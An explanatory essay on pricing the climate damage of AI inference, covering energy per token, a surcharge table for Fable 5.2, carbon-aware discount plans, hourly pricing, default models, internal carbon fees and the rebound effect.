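Electricity is a small part of a developer's costs, and costs only partly determine its prices. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits greater efficiency, but the gains it quantifies are much smaller: a 20 per cent cut in the cost of serving a model and a gain of just over 15 per cent in generating tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cites pressure from cheaper Chinese models as another cause. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December, which would not change the energy they use.

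Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charged widely different prices for the same open model, with a standard deviation in some cases of up to 1.7 times the average price. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but the researchers thought the spread was surprisingly large.

The price of cached tokens shows the problem most clearly. Couch estimated that they use 39 Wh per million, based on Anthropic's price at the time, which was a tenth of the price of fresh tokens. Anthropic charges one-fortieth for Fable 5.2, so the same method would now give about 10 Wh, even if reading a cache takes as much energy as before.

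The price also doesn't depend on how clean the electricity is. *The Carbon Line Item*, an engineering blog post, estimates that two identical requests at the same price can differ fivefold in emissions, depending on which data centre processes them and when.

### A price list with the damage included

Couch's factors are still the most convenient basis for a price schedule, and Bahi records them in the TokWatt database. The table multiplies them by 7.6 cents of climate damage per kWh and compares the result with the list price of Fable 5.2. The last row covers a million tokens in roughly the same proportions as Zeke Hausfather's agent log, with 96 per cent cached, and leaves out the small premium for storing text in the cache.

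| One million tokens | Energy | Climate damage | List price | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 390 Wh | 3.0 cents | $8.00 | 0.4 per cent |
| Cached input | 39 Wh | 0.3 cents | $0.20 | 1.5 per cent |
| Output | 1,950 Wh | 14.8 cents | $40.00 | 0.4 per cent |
| Typical agent work | 59 Wh | 0.45 cents | $0.64 | 0.7 per cent |

The prices of fresh input and output rise by the same percentage only because Couch took their energy ratio from Anthropic's prices. He cites an analysis suggesting that, in requests of a few thousand tokens, writing a token takes about 15 times as much computing as reading one. Anthropic charges five times as much for it. A price schedule based on real measurements would probably differ.

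If demand elasticity is between 0.7 and 1.1, a 0.7 per cent price rise would reduce agent use by about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. Including local air pollution would bring the price rise to about 1 per cent at most. Few customers would notice the environmental charge among ordinary price changes, such as Anthropic's 20 per cent cut to input and output prices between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

The charge would raise the prices of small models by a larger percentage. If GPT-6 Luna, which costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, uses a sixth as much energy per token as Fable 5.2, the charge adds about 5 per cent to its price. The increase would still be smaller in cents, at 2.5 cents per million output tokens on Luna and 15 cents on Fable 5.2. The gap between their output prices would grow from $39.50 to about $39.62, and a business that already pays $39.50 more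 for better answers is unlikely to reconsider because of another 12 cents.

For the data-centre operator, by contrast, the charge would roughly double the cost of power.

### A discount for a slower or weaker answer

A discount can be much larger than the surcharge in the table. *Greening AI Inference with Accuracy and Latency-aware User Incentives* (Siris, Stamou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper subscription for people who let the provider answer some requests more slowly, and with a less accurate model, when the electricity is dirty.

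They begin with another team's measurements on a test system. Using models that were 3 per cent less accurate cut emissions by 20 per cent, and using models that were 12 per cent less accurate cut them by 80 per cent. When requests shared chips, emissions fell by 19 per cent, but answers took 12 per cent longer.

Siris and colleagues then combine a user's preferences in one formula:

value of the service = λ × value of accuracy + (1 − λ) × value of speed

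Each user gives accuracy a weight λ between 0 and 1 and speed a weight of 1 − λ, so a user with λ = 0.9 gives accuracy nine times the weight of speed. In the model, a slight delay hardly reduces the value of speed, but that value drops abruptly once the delay passes a threshold. "Green" users tolerate more delay and less accuracy than "high-quality" users. Every user pays a charge of p × (1 − r), where r is the share of emissions avoided, and chooses the combination of speed and accuracy that leaves the most value after the charge.

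At p = 0.3, a high-quality user who weights accuracy and speed equally cuts emissions by 55 per cent by accepting 93 per cent of the best accuracy and a 4 per cent delay. A high-quality user who gives accuracy much more weight (λ = 0.9) keeps full accuracy and accepts a 6 per cent delay.

Charging separately for every request would be inconvenient, so the researchers use the result to design two monthly plans. They applied the model to the Greek grid in April 2024, with a target of at most 220 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. The grid met the target on 15 of the 30 days, and on those days all customers would get the best service. On the other 15, customers on the cheaper plan would get at least 96 per cent of the best accuracy and wait at most 3 per cent longer. In return, they would pay about 27 per cent less.

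The study gives no total saving for the month. Its trade-offs imply a cut of about 30 per cent on the worst day and none on half of the days, so the total would probably be less than a fifth. The researchers chose the preference curves themselves rather than surveying users, and they call the numbers illustrative, so nobody yet knows how many people would take the plan. Because p is in units of user satisfaction, the 27 per cent is hard to read as a price in money.

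The discount is also far larger than the environmental benefit. A 27 per cent discount on a $20-a-month plan is worth $65 a year, while cutting the climate damage from 20 chat messages a day by a fifth is worth less than 7 cents a year. A company might still offer the plan because smaller models and shared chips reduce its computing costs. Those savings would fund the discount, and the lower emissions would be a by-product.

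### Pricing by hour and by place

The Chinese developer DeepSeek already varies its prices by the hour. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Chinese time on weekdays, with rates halved at all other times. A million output tokens from its V4-Flash model cost $1.32 at peak hours and 66 cents otherwise, up from 28 cents before the change in August 2026. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that the company wanted customers to move work to less congested periods.

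Pricing that reduces congestion does not necessarily reduce pollution. On a grid with a lot of solar power, electricity can be cleanest in the middle of the working day, so a night discount could raise emissions. Resellers can also withhold the discount from their customers. In APIYI's *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026), a reseller announced that it would charge the peak rate at all hours, so its customers would save nothing by waiting.

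Developers also charge more when customers need their data to stay in one region. Anthropic adds 10 per cent for work that must run in the United States, and OpenAI adds the same for regional processing with its newer models. On a million tokens of typical agent work with Fable 5.2, 10 per cent is about 6 cents, which is 14 times the cost of the climate damage from that work. So companies can price by location when they have a reason to. But customers who insist on one region also prevent the developer from sending their work to a cleaner grid elsewhere.

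Customers would have little reason to respond to an hourly carbon price. Suppose a grid emits 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh at noon and 0.5 kg in the evening. The damage from a million tokens of agent work is 0.2 cents at noon and 0.6 cents in the evening, and hardly anybody would delay a job to save the difference. For the operator, the difference is 5.7 cents per kWh, nearly as much as it might pay for the power. So the customer only needs to say whether a job can wait, and the operator can choose when to run it. AI companies already have some of that freedom with half-price batch services, and could use it to run jobs when power is clean as well as when chips are idle.

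The results from real systems are modest. In 2021 Google researchers described a system that delays flexible jobs, such as processing videos. It lowered power use by 1 to 2 per cent in the hours when they wanted to reduce emissions. *The Carbon Line Item* says that the realistic gain from moving flexible work is often a low double-digit percentage, and that simple rules capture most of it. The two figures are compatible because much of a data centre's work cannot be delayed.

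Users can't wait until morning for a chat answer, but the computation can be moved to another site. In the main simulation by Han and colleagues, this cut carbon emissions by at most 7 per cent. The test system behind the proposal by Siris and colleagues cut emissions by much more, but mostly by using weaker models.

### Four things a company could do

Developers can change their default settings or charge their own staff, so they do not have to rely on customers to respond to a price.

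| Measure | Who acts | Who has to respond | Can it reduce free use's damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible surcharge | Developer | Paying customers | No |
| Discount for flexible work | Developer and operator | Customers whose work can wait | Hardly |
| Smaller model by default | Developer or deployer | Nobody, if the answers are good enough | Yes |
| Internal carbon fee | Senior managers | The company's product teams | Yes |

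**Visible surcharge.** People respond more to a charge they see before they buy. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested this in a supermarket by showing the sales tax of about 7 per cent on the price tags of some goods. Sales of those goods fell by about 8 per cent, even though shoppers had always paid the tax at the till. A developer that wanted a surcharge to have an effect should therefore include it in the advertised token price, where engineers compare models, rather than at the bottom of the monthly invoice. Relative to the price, however, the climate charge on agent work is about a tenth of the supermarket tax.

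**Discount for flexible work.** AI customers respond to large discounts. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that while OpenAI was discounting two models in the summer of 2026, daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold. Most of the gain in market share came from other developers. These customers did not have to wait for their answers, so this is only indirect evidence about flexible work, but it suggests that many businesses can rearrange their work quickly when the saving is large enough.

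Providers could make a smaller model the default, since many people keep whatever setting they are given. In a German trial with nearly 42,000 households, about 69 per cent of those who signed an electricity contract online took green power when the website had already selected it, compared with 7 per cent when they had to select it themselves. A default works even if users don't understand watt-hours, and it applies to free users too.

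The saving depends on how often the small model fails. If it uses a sixth of the energy and users repeat one question in ten with the large model, total energy falls by 73 per cent. If they repeat half of the questions, it falls by only a third. Defaulting to the small model wastes energy once users repeat more than five questions in six. A developer can measure how often users repeat questions and adjust the default for each kind of question. It should also tell users how to switch, because saving a fraction of a cent doesn't justify hiding a reduction in quality.

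The best-known internal carbon fee is Microsoft's. The company began charging its divisions for their emissions in 2012 and used the money for projects such as renewable power and efficiency. In 2019 it nearly doubled the fee to $15 a tonne, and in 2020 it began extending the fee to more of its supply chain. At $15 a tonne, electricity that emits 0.4 kg per kWh costs a division an extra 0.6 cents per kWh, about 8 per cent of the damage from those emissions if it is valued at $190 a tonne.

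Microsoft's total emissions were about 23 per cent higher in its 2024 financial year than in 2020, largely because it was building data centres. This does not prove that its internal carbon fee failed, because emissions might have grown faster without it. A trial at Yale University provides better evidence because it had a comparison group. Campus buildings that faced a carbon charge of $40 a tonne cut their energy use more than buildings that did not.

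An internal fee suits AI because it can be charged to the people who decide on features that customers never pay for. If a product team added a short automatic answer to a search engine and the model ran a billion times a day, the team would owe about $740,000 a year at $15 a tonne, and nearly 13 times as much at $190. It would have to justify that expense in its budget, and might show the answer only when someone asks for it. The fee would achieve much less if the company calculated it from market-based emissions, because a team might owe nothing if the company had matched its electricity use with clean-power certificates.

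### When savings lead to more use

When greater efficiency makes answers cheaper and people ask for more of them, the extra use cancels part of the efficiency gain. This is the rebound effect. When the extra use is large enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

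Whether a more efficient model reduces total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose a better model halves both the energy and the price of an answer. If the elasticity is 0.7, use rises by about 62 per cent and total energy falls by 19 per cent instead of 50. If it is 1.1, use more than doubles and total energy rises by 7 per cent, an example of the Jevons paradox. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity just above one and see limited scope for the paradox. The elasticity of total use is probably lower, since their figure includes switching between hosts.

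Their data also show a slower kind of rebound. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they moved to better models instead of saving the money. Short-run elasticities do not capture this shift, or the new uses people find once a model is good enough.

Putting a price on the damage makes sense because a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide still applies when computing gets cheaper. If people use more AI at a price that covers the harm, the extra use is worth more to them than the damage it does. Saving electricity alone also prompts little extra use, because it barely lowers the price. If the operator pays 7 cents per kWh, halving the electricity used for agent work would cut the price of that work by only about 0.3 per cent.

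A discount for flexible work carries more risk. With a price elasticity of 0.7, halving the price would lead customers to submit about 62 per cent more of that work. Even if running it in cleaner hours cut the emissions from each job by 15 per cent, total emissions from that work would rise by 38 per cent. The company could avoid this by also charging more for urgent work, so that the average price stayed the same.

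### Would a "green" plan be greener?

A developer could let customers pay extra for clean power, but this would be easy to abuse. Suppose the developer has already bought enough clean power to match 40 per cent of its electricity use, and the customers who pay extra account for 10 per cent of that use. It can assign them a quarter of the clean power it already had, collect the extra money and emit as much as before. A charge of $2 a month would also be about 70 times the cost of the climate damage caused by someone who sends 20 chat messages a day.

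An honest plan would have to pay for clean power that nobody would otherwise have built. Whenever the developer assigned existing clean power to the plan, it would also have to raise the emissions it reports for its other users. An independent auditor could check both. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 already bans companies from using offsets to claim that a product has no effect on the climate.

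Using clean electricity for every customer would be simpler. If new clean electricity costs 3 cents more per kWh, a million tokens of agent work on Fable 5.2 would cost about 0.2 cents more, a rise of 0.3 per cent. That increase is so small that there is little reason to make clean electricity optional.

### Who gets the weaker answers?

The charge would hardly affect poor people who use a chatbot, since 20 messages a day would add 33 cents a year. A small business that builds on the cheapest models would face a larger percentage increase, about 5 per cent, but that is 2.5 cents per million output tokens. The charge would do more harm if a company responded by shrinking its free plan, because people who rely on that plan may be unable to pay for a paid one. Charging product teams rather than users for the damage makes this less likely, provided the teams can save money by making the free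 service more efficient.

Discounts for weaker answers raise a harder problem, because the people who most need the discount would get worse service. A small loss of accuracy may not matter in a birthday poem, but it could matter in an answer about a medicine or an eviction notice. Siris and colleagues mention a variant that would let customers choose, in which a full-quality answer uses more of their monthly allowance when the grid is dirty. A developer could also exempt a set number of important questions each month, at a cost of a few cents per user.
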